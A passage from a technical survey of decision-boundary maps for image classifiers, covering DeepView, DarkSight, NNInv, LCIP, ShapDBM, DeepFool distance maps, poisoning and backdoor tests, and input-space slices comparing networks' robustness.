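Schulz and colleagues first mapped a 20-layer ResNet with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 300 random test images. To check the layout, they predicted the network's label for each image from its five nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were correct for 96.3% of the images, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used only pixel distances. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Some of DeepView's advantage over pixel distances is expected, because its distance already uses the network's outputs, which determine the labels being predicted.

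They also checked how often the background colour at an image's position matched the label the network gave the original image. It matched 99.5% of the time for images used to build the map and 83.3% of the time for images held back. The lower figure is the better guide to how accurate the colours are between known images, which is where readers mostly want to use the map.

The researchers made one adversarial example using the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, and added it to the 300 images. On the map, it fell in a small area of a wrong class, surrounded by the region for ships. They zoomed in and generated images at several positions around it. Four of these looked much alike, but the network classified them as ship, then car, then ship again. The map therefore showed an area where the network classified images as cars that people would recognise as ships. It did not lead the researchers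 to the adversarial example, however, since they had added it to the data themselves.

The second experiment used a backdoor, which an attacker plants by adding a small pattern to some training images and changing their labels to a target class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears. Schulz and colleagues included such images when they trained a four-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network still had 90% accuracy on clean test images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

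They then mapped 600 test images, 20 of which carried the pattern. Some images labelled as trousers appeared unexpectedly close to the bags. In that area, the inverse projection produced bags with a distinctive pattern in the top right corner, and the network classified them as trousers. The map's colours were right for 95.0% of held-out images. The result is encouraging for someone who already has a few images with the pattern. Without any, the inverse projection would have had no examples of the pattern, and the map would probably have looked normal.

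The distance calculation took around 90 seconds on a desktop computer, but the time it takes grows with the number of pairs. There are 44,850 pairs among 300 images and almost 50 million among the full 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Newen and Müller adapted DeepView to models trained without class labels in *Unsupervised DeepView*. As a substitute for uncertainty, they use local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For evenly spread points, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on a plane. They estimate the dimensionality at an input from the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbours, as −1 / ((1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)). They then combine this estimate with the model's own uncertainty and colour the background by how unusual the result is.

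They rely on earlier work which found that adversarial examples tend to have high local dimensionality. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a deliberate perturbation from an ordinary mistake made with high confidence. An unusual area on such a map may deserve a closer look, but its colour does not measure how large a perturbation must be to change the classifier's answer.

### DarkSight: a layout from predictions alone

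DeepView combines the network's outputs with distances between images, whereas DarkSight, which Xu, Park and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, uses only the outputs. "Dark knowledge" means the information in the smaller probabilities. For example, a network might give two images the same 95% for cat, but give one 3% for dog and the other 3% for car.

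DarkSight trains a very simple second classifier, the student, to imitate the original one, the teacher. The student works on the plane. It has one bell-shaped cloud for each class, and gives a position a high probability for a class when that class's cloud is dense there compared with the others. Training adjusts the clouds and the positions of the dots together, so as to minimise

(1/N) Σ ½ [KL(Tᵢ, Sᵢ) + KL(Sᵢ, Tᵢ)],

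where Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for image i, and KL(P, Q) = Σ Pₖ ln(Pₖ/Qₖ) measures how far one list of probabilities is from another.

Two dimensions were enough for the student to imitate the teacher closely. Xu and colleagues tested DarkSight on 10,000 images from each of three collections. The student's predictions matched the teacher's on 99.9% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, 99.7% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of those in CIFAR-100.

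In DarkSight's MNIST plot, the teacher's confidence falls from the centre of each cluster towards its edge. t-SNE plots of the same network mixed images classified with high and low confidence throughout the clusters. On CIFAR-10, DarkSight placed 38 images that the network could not clearly classify as birds or planes along a curve between those two clusters. t-SNE crowded them into a small area, which made them hard to see. The researchers chose the criteria for this comparison themselves. t-SNE did better on one criterion, keeping each image next to the few with the most similar outputs, when they applied it directly to the probabilities.

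The density of points in a DarkSight plot provides another measure of certainty. An image in a sparse part of the plot has an unusual combination of probabilities, even if its highest probability is ordinary. When Xu and colleagues had the classifier skip images in sparse areas, its accuracy on the rest generally rose more than when they used the density of t-SNE plots.

DarkSight is poorly suited to comparing robustness, because the best position for an image depends only on its class probabilities. An image that a tiny perturbation would push into another class can therefore share a spot with one that would withstand a large perturbation. DarkSight also has no inverse projection, so the teacher never receives an input for the white space between the points. The student can assign a class to every point on the plane, but a background coloured this way would show the student's predictions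 rather than the teacher's.

### Two classifiers, one inverse projection

DeepView and DarkSight both arrange the data according to one classifier's outputs, so two classifiers get different layouts, and the same pixel stands for a different image on each map. A reader can still compare general features, such as whether an adversarial example lies on an island in both maps, but has to look up individual images to find the corresponding places.

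If both classifiers use the same inverse projection, each pixel stands for the same image on both maps, so the maps can differ only where the classifiers classify that image differently. An inverse projection based on pixel distances favours neither classifier, but in the CIFAR-10 test such a layout hardly reflected the network's classes. A designer could instead build a DeepView layout for one network and run both networks on the images generated from it. This gives a better layout for the first network, but it may place images close together that only the second network distinguishes.

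In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) drew several classifiers on one neutral map. Their inverse projection, NNInv, is a neural network with four hidden layers that takes a position on the plane and outputs an image. They project the data with any method, then train NNInv to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and the real image at each position. This training doesn't use the classifiers.

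Espadoto and colleagues tested the map on two pairs of classes: the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, and handbags and shirts from Fashion-MNIST. For every pixel, NNInv generated an image and all the classifiers voted on its class. The pixel became red or blue according to the majority, with a stronger colour for a clearer majority and white for a tie. The classifiers included logistic regression, support vector machines, a decision tree and a random forest. The paper counts nine classifiers but names ten, which matters slightly because an odd number can't tie.

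On the MNIST map with a t-SNE layout, the two digits lay close together but had a sharp boundary. UMAP put a wide gap between them, but this gap was a product of the layout, and the classifiers disagreed inside it about where one digit ended and the other began. Someone looking only at the dots would probably have thought the UMAP picture showed an easier problem.

The classifiers disagree in the white areas of this map, but they may still agree on every digit that a person would actually write. NNInv's images are blurrier than the originals, and halfway between a 1 and a 7 it produces a hybrid, so the classifiers may disagree only about images like these. The votes also leave out confidence, so the map looks the same whether the classifiers are split with 51% confidence or with 99%. The classifiers agree where the colour is strong, but they may all be wrong.

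The size of a coloured area is also easy to misread. Moving by one pixel may barely change the generated image in one part of the map but change it a lot in another, so two classifiers that disagree on 10% of the pixels do not necessarily disagree on 10% of images. Espadoto and colleagues show this rate of change in a separate picture, a gradient map, by comparing the images generated on opposite sides of each pixel.

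With two classifiers and two classes, a designer could give each of the four combinations of answers its own colour, or subtract one classifier's confidence from the other's at every pixel. It would also be wise to repeat the DeepView check for each classifier, comparing the background colours with its answers for real held-out images. If the colours match 95% of one classifier's answers but 60% of the other's, much of the visible difference between the two may come from the inverse projection.

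A shared map of this kind is practical because NNInv is fast. It converts a position into an image in less than 10 milliseconds in a web browser on a laptop. A whole map takes seconds, compared with minutes or tens of minutes for two older methods.

### A map covers only a surface

Even a map with perfect images has a more basic limitation. Wang and Telea (2024) argued that all existing inverse projections reach only a surface in the input space, and *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument. An inverse projection turns two numbers into an image that changes smoothly as the numbers change, so the images it generates form a surface, like a bent sheet of paper in a room. A finer grid only adds more points on that surface. Because the input space has 3,072 dimensions, nearly all possible inputs lie off it.

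Wang (2025) checked this in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* by estimating the intrinsic dimensionality of decision maps, roughly the number of independent directions in which their images vary. Existing methods covered only a small portion of the data's intrinsic dimensionality.

A decision map shows only where the classifier's boundary crosses the sheet, so it can miss the nearest part of the boundary, which may be just above or below the sheet. For example, suppose two linear classifiers, C and D, take three input coordinates, and the inverse projection always sets the third to 0.

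| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Score | x₁ | x₁ + 10x₃ |
| Boundary on the map | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0 |
| Confidence at (2, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Distance to the boundary at (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.20 |

The maps of C and D are identical, including the shading, because the two scores are equal wherever x₃ is 0. But D's boundary is about ten times as close as C's. An attacker can change D's answer with a small move in the third coordinate, which the map doesn't show.

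A map can still provide an upper limit on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. If two pixels have different colours, the boundary is no farther from the first pixel's generated image than the second pixel's generated image is. A successful attack provides the same kind of limit. A large block of one colour, like a failed attack, does not rule out a nearby boundary.

DeepView could show an adversarial example because the researchers had included it in the data, which made the inverse projection bend the surface to pass close to it. Flat slices through real images avoid the errors of a learned inverse projection, but like the surface, they leave out everything that lies outside them.

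### LCIP: moving the surface

Wang and colleagues designed LCIP (loss-controlled inverse projection) so that a user can move the sheet. A projection keeps two numbers for each image and loses the rest of the information. LCIP trains one network, the encoder, to summarise the lost information in 16 more numbers, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the image from all 18. A third network learns to predict the image's position on the plane from the 16 numbers alone, and training penalises the encoder when the predictions are accurate, so the encoder learns to leave out whatever the projection already contains. With MNIST and t-SNE, the position determined which digit the decoder produced, and the 16 numbers determined the style of the handwriting.

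The user picks a source position on the map and a target image. A slider then moves the source's 16 numbers towards the target's:

new image at y = Decoder(y, z(y) + α · K(y) · Δz)

Here z(y) is the usual set of 16 numbers at position y, interpolated from nearby images, and Δz is the target's numbers minus the source's. The slider sets α. K(y) is 1 at the source and decreases with distance, so the sheet bulges near the source and stays in place farther away. A negative α pushes the sheet in the opposite direction.

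To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues generated images at 100 × 100 positions and counted the directions that each accounted for at least 5% of the variation around a point. The count was about 2 with the slider at zero. It rose to about 3 when they applied the change to the whole map and pooled the images from 50 slider settings. They expect more targets to raise it further. Moving the slider therefore lets the user explore a roughly three-dimensional region instead of a two-dimensional surface, but that region is still a tiny part of the 784-dimensional input space of MNIST images.

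There is little evidence that this helps people examine a classifier. The only decision maps in the evaluation use artificial data with three dimensions and six classes, where a moving surface can cover much of the space. Wang and colleagues also ran a study with 15 participants, but it tested the generated images, not whether people could read the maps. Participants asked to tell real animal faces from generated ones were right 39.67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This partly answers the objection to blurry images, at least for animal faces.

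LCIP doesn't use a classifier to build its inverse projection, so two networks can share it. Their maps are comparable as long as both use the same source, target and slider settings. LCIP probably still can't reproduce small adversarial perturbations. Wang and colleagues say that it is limited to combinations of the existing data, and its decoder learns to produce ordinary images, whereas an attacker can add patterns that no ordinary image contains. Users also can't easily predict what the slider will change, because that depends on what information the projection lost.

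### ShapDBM: a better layout on the same kind of surface

On complicated photographs, a layout based on pixels often breaks each class into many fragments, so the map makes a good classifier look erratic. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) arranges the images by their Shapley values instead. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that pixel's information becomes available, taken over many combinations of the other pixels. Two images of the same digit in different colours may have very different pixels but similar Shapley values, because the classifier relies on the same parts of both. ShapDBM projects the Shapley values, then trains NNInv to turn positions on that layout back into ordinary images.

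The researchers measured map accuracy, the share of images for which the map's colour at the image's position matches the classifier's prediction. They used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-4 (only the airplanes, cats, deer and ships from CIFAR-10).

| Data | Accuracy of the classifier | Map accuracy, pixel layout | Map accuracy, Shapley layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
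| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The gain on SVHN is large enough to make an unusable map readable. On the other two collections, the Shapley layout was slightly worse by this measure, though it separated the classes of CIFAR-4 more visibly. A map accuracy of 44.4% means that more than half of the images lie in areas whose colour doesn't match the classifier's prediction for them. For example, most of the airplanes lay in areas coloured for other classes, often ships. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, map accuracy stayed below 20% in the first attempts.

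Watkin and colleagues used the SVHN map to look for ways to improve the classifier. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate regions, some for bright digits on a dark background and some for the reverse. When the team filtered the images of those two digits to keep only the edges, the classifier's accuracy rose by 1.3%, twice the gain earlier researchers got by filtering every class. In actual use, nobody knows in advance which images show a 3 or a 7, so the gain would carry over only if the filter didn't need the labels.

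The method is slow. Computing the Shapley values for SVHN took about 21 hours, although a sample of 10,000 images took about 3 hours and gave an equally accurate map. The generated images are also poor, and on CIFAR-4 they do not resemble the originals. A classifier's predictions on unrecognisable images reveal little about how it will classify photographs. Watkin and colleagues consider the poor resemblance harmless because they want the map to show the classifier's behaviour, not the data, and they argue that images farther from the data are better for exploring that behaviour.

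Shapley values depend on the classifier, so two classifiers again get two layouts, and comparing them pixel by pixel requires using one layout for both. The inverse projection still produces a single fixed surface, so classifiers like C and D would look the same on it.

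## Maps of distance to the decision boundary: confident regions that are fragile

Most decision maps use brightness to show confidence, so readers can mistake a fragile bright area for a safe one. In *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) found such areas by drawing the distance to the decision boundary on the same kind of map.

Their main example is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained it on 5,000 images, laid out the data with t-SNE and used NNInv to turn each pixel of the map into an image. The confidence map is bright almost everywhere, with darker bands only along the borders between digits. On this map, the network looks equally reliable everywhere away from the borders.

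The distance map shows, for each pixel, the size of the smallest change found that alters the network's answer. Its brightness varies in complicated ways within each digit's region, and some regions are dark throughout. The network is nearly certain of its answers in these dark regions, but comparatively small changes would flip them.

The confidence map looks so uniform partly because softmax probabilities level off quickly away from the boundary. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that once they level off, they carry little information about how difficult an input is. With two classes, a score gap of 6 gives a confidence of 0.998 and a gap of 20 gives 0.999999998. On a scale with 256 shades, the brightest shade covers every confidence above 0.996, so pixels with these two confidences look the same.

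A map of the score gap itself would not level off in this way. The same paper argues that a network's scores typically grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary, but the ratio of score to distance can differ between networks and between regions of one network. In the earlier example of two linear classifiers, B had the higher score but the closer boundary. Making a distance map therefore requires searching for the boundary at every pixel.

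### How DeepFool finds a small change

Machado and colleagues run this search with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of using a fixed size. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a linear classifier with two classes, where the shortest path to the boundary has an exact formula:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

Here f(x) is the score and w is the list of weights. For classifier B at (2, 0), the score is 5 and the weights are (10, 0), so r is (−0.5, 0), which moves the point exactly onto the boundary.

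A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it with a linear classifier that has the same score and gradient at the current image. It moves the image to that classifier's boundary, makes a new approximation there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Suppose the input is a single number x and the score is x² − 1, with a boundary at 1. From x = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so DeepFool moves x down by 0.75 to 1.25. The next two steps take it to 1.025 and 1.0003. Since the steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which puts x at 0.98, past the boundary.

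With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each competing class k and moves towards the nearest:

distance to class k ≈ |f_k(x) − f_top(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_top(x)‖

The numerator is the gap between the score of class k and that of the predicted class. The denominator measures how fast this gap changes as the image changes. Suppose a network predicts "cat", with "dog" 2 points behind and "ship" 6 points behind. If the denominator is 1 for dog and 20 for ship, the estimated distances are 2 and 0.3. The boundary with ship is therefore the nearest, although softmax gives ship a probability of only 0.002 and dog 0.12.

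Confidence depends only on the score gaps, whereas DeepFool divides those gaps by how steeply they change with the input. Temperature scales both equally, so it cancels out when the attack uses the scores. At a temperature of 0.01, where FGSM could not move B's point, DeepFool's formula still gives a change of −0.5. Engineers can therefore compare distance maps of two networks without calibrating the networks first, as they would need to for confidence maps.

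DeepFool takes the best step at each stage, which does not guarantee the smallest perturbation overall. As with any attack, its distances are upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary, so a pixel may be bright only because the search went in a poor direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the method to compare networks. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its image and averaged these ratios over the test set.

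| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 |

The more accurate network was less robust on CIFAR-10 but more robust on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, FGSM made the two networks look almost equally robust because its estimates of the distance to the decision boundary were at least four to five times too large. These are small networks from a decade ago, but they show that neither accuracy nor a rough attack can safely replace a careful measurement of that distance.

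### The coloured border is not the boundary

Pixels equally far from a coloured border on a decision map can have quite different distances to the boundary in the data space, so readers can misjudge how safe a position is if they look for the nearest pixel of another colour. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, using artificial data in 50 dimensions. The problem appeared even with logistic regression, a linear classifier they used to keep the boundaries simple.

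The mismatch arises partly because the inverse projection stretches the map unevenly and partly because the nearest boundary may lie off the map's surface. DeepFool can change every number in the image, so its search can leave the surface. The earlier linear classifiers C and D had identical decision maps, but their distance maps would differ, with values of 2 and 0.20 at the same pixel. However, each search starts from an image on the surface, so the distance map's values apply only to those generated images.

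Rodrigues and colleagues tried three ways to estimate the distance:

- They found the nearest pixel of another colour, then searched the straight line between the two pixels' images for the place where the classifier's answer changes.
- They replaced that pixel with the nearest real data point that the classifier assigns to another class, and searched the line to it in the same way.
- They searched for adversarial perturbations.

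On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarial map was almost black. The researchers investigated and found they could easily create an adversarial example for nearly every image. For their later maps, they chose the estimate based on real data points as the best balance of quality and speed. But this estimate can make a fragile network look safe, because the direction of another data point is rarely the shortest way to the boundary. The black map was harder to read, but it showed the network's fragility, which was the most important fact about it.

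The newer tool is faster. Machado and colleagues adapted DeepFool to process thousands of images at once, and their version computes a 300 × 300 pixel map in less than a second on an ordinary computer.

The distances in each map are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is a problem for anyone using the colours to compare two classifiers. A fair comparison needs one scale for both maps, in the original units. The tool does show the exact value when a user points at a pixel.

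### Distance to the training data

A network can also be confident about an image that is unlike anything in its training data. To find such places, Machado and colleagues drew two more layers. For the image x(p) at pixel p, they calculated

D_train(p) = the smallest ‖x(p) − t‖ over all training images t

D_same(p) = the smallest ‖x(p) − t‖ over training images t whose label matches the network's prediction for x(p).

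On the MNIST map, these distances go up to 8.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of an image's 784 values by about 0.29 would move it that far.

Both distances are small throughout the region for the digit 1, even in a part where the layout contains no training images. Handwritten 1s vary little, so the inverse projection reproduces them well. D_same is large in one area at the border between 2 and 6. Machado and colleagues conclude that the network is probably extending the class "2" too far from its training examples, which the confidence map does not show.

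D_same is never smaller than D_train, because it is computed over fewer images. Where D_same is larger, the nearest training image has a different label from the one the network predicts. A reader could subtract one layer from the other to find all such places.

When two classifiers share a training set and an inverse projection, their D_train maps are identical, and their D_same maps can differ only where their predictions differ. These maps help explain why a particular prediction has little support, but they can't show which classifier is more robust. An image can be close to a training image of the right class and also close to the boundary. Ordinary distance is also a crude measure of similarity. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels can produce a large distance, even though the two images look almost the same to a person.

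### Where the plane is stretched

The next layer shows how strongly the inverse projection stretches the plane. The Jacobian at a pixel is a table of the rates at which each number in the image changes as the position moves right or up. Machado and colleagues square all the entries, add them and take the square root:

stretching(p) = √( Σᵢ [ (∂xᵢ/∂p₁)² + (∂xᵢ/∂p₂)² ] )

If the image changes at a rate of 3 when the position moves right and 4 when it moves up, the stretching is √(9 + 16) = 5. This exact calculation gives a sharper picture than the gradient maps of Espadoto and colleagues, which compare the images on either side of each pixel.

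In areas of high stretching, neighbouring pixels represent very different images. Machado and colleagues point to three such areas on the MNIST map. One is deep inside a single digit's region, where it does little harm. The other two are close to coloured borders, so the exact position of those borders is unreliable. The stretching depends only on the inverse projection, so two classifiers mapped with the same inverse projection have the same unreliable areas.

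A related layer measures how fast the classifier's scores change as the position moves across the map. This rate varies a lot inside regions where the confidence is close to 1 throughout. When the researchers sampled images along a line through an area with high values, the digits visibly changed shape, while in an area with low values they stayed much the same. A region of uniform confidence can therefore contain quite varied images.

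### Retraining with wrong labels

Machado and colleagues also tested whether retraining easily changes the dark areas of the distance map. They chose 10 positions in a fragile region, generated the corresponding images, gave them wrong labels and added them to the 5,000 training images. After retraining, the region for the digit 9 had expanded all the way between two other regions. Another 10 images, from a second fragile area, made the region for 0 wrap around and join the new points.

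For a sharper test, the researchers used a layer that shows the sensitivity of each class, which is the length of the gradient of that class's score with respect to the image. Sensitivity for the digit 1 is high only inside its own region, while for the digit 4 it is high across much of the map. The map changed visibly when they added 10 mislabelled images in an area of high sensitivity, but barely changed when they then added 100 in an area of low sensitivity.

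Ten times as many wrong labels had much less effect, which suggests that retraining alone does not always change the map substantially, even though it starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. But the evidence is a few examples that the researchers judged by eye. A stronger test would retrain the network several times on the original 5,000 images, measure how much the map varies, and compare many sensitive and insensitive areas.

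The mislabelled images also lie exactly on the surface that the map shows, because the researchers generated them from the map's pixels. The map is therefore well suited to showing their effect. The same number of wrong labels elsewhere in the input space might not visibly change the map.

These tests concern changes to the training data, whereas robustness concerns changes to the input of a trained classifier. The two may be related, but a network that withstands wrong training labels could still be easy to attack. Sensitivity also depends on temperature, because multiplying all scores by 10 makes every gradient ten times as long. Two networks therefore need calibration before their sensitivity maps can be compared.

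### Two networks before and after poisoning

Retraining produces a second classifier, so the maps from before and after it can be used to compare two models. Machado and colleagues report accuracy for one such comparison on ciFAIR, a version of CIFAR without duplicate images. A ResNet turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a three-layer network classifies these numbers. Each pixel of the map therefore represents a list of 4,096 numbers rather than a photograph, so a distance on the map does not measure how much a photograph would have to change.

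The researchers trained one network on 5,000 clean examples. To simulate an attacker poisoning the training data, they then generated extra points close to the decision boundary, labelled them all as class 0, and trained new networks of the same design on the clean and poisoned points together.

| | Clean data | 100 poisoned points added | 250 poisoned points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the ten classes | 87.7% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
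| Accuracy on class 0 | 83.1% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy on class 2 | 90.0% | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy on class 6 | 89.9% | 91.0% | 87.8% |

On the map drawn after the attack, class 0 has new regions and the regions of several other classes have different shapes. Overall test accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points with 100 poisoned points and 2.2 with 250, so someone who saw only the two pictures would probably overestimate the damage.

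The picture may still be right, because a network that corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones keeps the same accuracy. Assuming classes of equal size, the accuracies for the ten classes imply that the network with 250 poisoned points gave a different answer from the clean network on at least 2.9% of test images. The true share could be much higher, and counting the test images on which the two networks differ would measure it.

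The colours also can't show which network is better, because the map contains no true labels. A new region for class 0 might correct earlier mistakes or introduce new ones. With 250 poisoned points, accuracy on class 0 rose by 3.7 percentage points. Machado and colleagues suggest that some of the poisoned points resembled real members of the class, or that training went better by chance. A simpler explanation is that a network that predicts class 0 more often will also correctly identify more of its real members. But with 100 poisoned points, accuracy on that class fell by 3.7 percentage points, so chance may have played a large part in both results.

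It can also be a mistake to assume that classifiers with similar maps are similarly accurate. Rodrigues and colleagues mapped four classifiers on ten classes of Fashion-MNIST and found that, for a given projection, the patterns were quite similar, even though the classifiers included a random forest with 83.3% accuracy and a convolutional network with 90.8%. That gap is more than 7 points, yet maps can look clearly different when accuracy differs by 2.

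Neither of the plain ciFAIR maps shows confidence or distance, so a reader cannot tell from them which network was more certain or more robust. When the researchers placed the poisoned points on the clean network's map, some looked far from any coloured border, but the distance layer showed that all of them were very close to the boundary. The researchers propose that a defender could spot an attack this way, but they had deliberately chosen points near the boundary, so the example does not show that the method would detect an attacker who chose points differently.

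### Does confidence identify fragile predictions?

The MNIST maps show one network that is highly confident in fragile areas. Other researchers have measured how well confidence predicts stability across whole test sets, and they found that it depends on how the input changes.

Han and colleagues found only a weak correlation between softmax confidence and average-case robustness to random noise in standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correlation was stronger, but still mild, in networks trained to have smaller gradients, which makes them more robust. Their fast estimate of robustness divides each score gap by the length of its gradient, as the first step of DeepFool does, and then by the noise level. The estimate took 2 seconds for 50 images on a graphics processor, compared with almost 20 minutes for testing 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

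They also picked the 25 most robust and 25 least robust images in each class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. It classified 92% of held-out images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. When they grouped the images by confidence instead, accuracy fell to 58% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The robust images tended to show brightly coloured objects that stood out from the background. This shows that robust and fragile images look different, but it does not directly measure how many fragile images have high confidence. The CIFAR-10 result also comes from only 50 held-out images, so the correlations are better evidence.

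In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied milder changes. They rotated each image slightly, changed its brightness and contrast, blurred it, added noise and compressed it. Their consistency score is the mean of the share of these six changes that kept the label and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is the mean of 0.83 and 0.90, or 0.87.

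They proved that a change can flip the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where γ is the gap between the two highest scores and Δ is the list of changes in all the scores. For a flip, some other class must gain at least γ on the predicted one. If the whole list of changes has length ‖Δ‖, the most that one score can gain on another is √2 · ‖Δ‖, which happens when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. With a gap of 5 and changes of length 3, the limit is 4.2, so the label can't flip.

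The score gap is therefore informative about stability, and Kalita and Singh used it in a test that needs no altered copies of a new image. They measured the largest score changes on a separate set of images and set a threshold from them. With 999 such images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖, where Δ is an image's largest score change. The test certifies a new image as stable if its score gap exceeds the threshold. The chance that an image is certified and still flips is at most 5% if it comes from the same source as the others. The bound held in all 84 runs, but it covers only the six mild changes, not changes chosen by an attacker.

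Consistency was less useful for finding wrong predictions. Kalita and Singh measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. In 201 evaluations on clean images, the consistency score did worse on average than confidence in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Networks trained on a collection of retinal scans also made many stable predictions that were wrong.

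The worst-case distance may be more informative than consistency under mild changes. *RAT* (2025) uses the distance to the boundary, which it calls the robust radius, as a confidence measure to detect misclassified inputs, and reports better results than with other common confidence measures on many benchmarks. This does not contradict Kalita and Singh, because a slight rotation or blur rarely moves an image towards the nearest boundary.

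Confidence fails most clearly when someone attacks the classifier. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent to change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255, then tried to tell the attacked images from clean ones. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence had an AUROC of 0.37. An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones, so a reader who trusted the bright areas of a confidence map would have trusted the attacked images more. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it by also penalising instability, but far fewer of those attacks succeed.

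## Planes through three images: two networks drawn on the same slice

A decision map depends on its inverse projection, which can distort a comparison before either network has classified anything. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, avoided this by cutting a flat slice through the input space. They choose three photographs x₁, x₂ and x₃ from CIFAR-10 and generate images of the form

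x(a, b) = x₁ + a · (x₂ − x₁) + b · (x₃ − x₁).

Three points determine a plane, and a and b are coordinates on it. The first photograph is at (0, 0), the second at (1, 0) and the third at (0, 1). The colour at each position shows the network's answer for the image generated there, as on a decision map. A second network can classify the same images.

Somepalli and colleagues make the second axis perpendicular to the first before plotting the plane, so if both axes have the same scale, a centimetre on the page stands for the same L2 distance everywhere.

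Each generated image blends the three photographs, with equal weights at a = b = 1/3. Outside the triangle whose corners are the photographs, at least one weight is negative, and colour values can leave the valid range. For example, a colour value that is 0 in the first photograph and 0.8 in the other two becomes 1.6 at a = b = 1. At most about 35% of each plot lies inside the triangle, because a triangle fills at most half of the rectangle around it and the plots extend 10% beyond the photographs on every side.

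Planes through random points would be less useful. When the researchers drew planes through images of random pixels, the plots were almost uniform. One network, DenseNet, classified all such images as birds. The researchers also proved that a network whose output changes slowly gives nearly the same output for almost all images of random pixels. This guarantee is weaker the faster the output changes, and it means little for a network that tiny perturbations can fool, so the plots are better evidence.

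### The same architecture trained twice

Two networks can differ by chance alone. Sarwate (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, lists several sources of randomness in training, including the initial weights and the order of the training images. Two runs can reach the same test accuracy and still classify some test images differently, a disagreement researchers call churn. Anyone comparing two architectures therefore needs to know how much two runs of the same architecture differ.

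Somepalli and colleagues measure this with a reproducibility score:

R = average over slices of (grid points where both networks predict the same class / all grid points)

They compute the score, R, on 500 slices with 2,500 grid points each, so each network classifies 1.25 million images. They liken R to "intersection over union", but the formula gives the share of points where the two networks agree. If they agree at 80 of 100 points, R is 0.80. Intersection over union would be 80 / 120, or 0.67, because each of the 20 disagreements adds two different answers to the union.

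In a supplement to the published version, Somepalli and colleagues give a table of the scores alongside the networks' agreement on ordinary test images and on test images altered by cropping, rotating, blurring and similar changes. Each row compares runs of one architecture that started from different random weights.

| Architecture | Agreement on slices | Agreement on test images | Agreement on altered test images |
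|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 86.6% | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 86.9% | 78.4% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.6% | 69.9% |

The first two are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The vision transformer and MLP-Mixer cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them. The four architectures rank in the same order in every column, but the networks disagree more on the slices than on the test images. For example, two ResNet-18 runs differ on 4% of test images and 16% of the slice.

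Two networks that each divided every slice equally among three classes, but in unrelated places, would still agree at a third of the points, so 0% is not the right baseline for these scores.

### Architecture, width and training

On one slice through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer classified part of the slice as automobile in run after run, while the convolutional networks did not. A fully connected network, which links every input number to every unit in its first layer, had more complicated and fragmented regions.

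The scores for pairs of different architectures followed the same pattern. The convolutional networks had very similar regions, even though only some of them have connections that skip layers. The vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and the fully connected network differed substantially from the convolutional networks and from one another.

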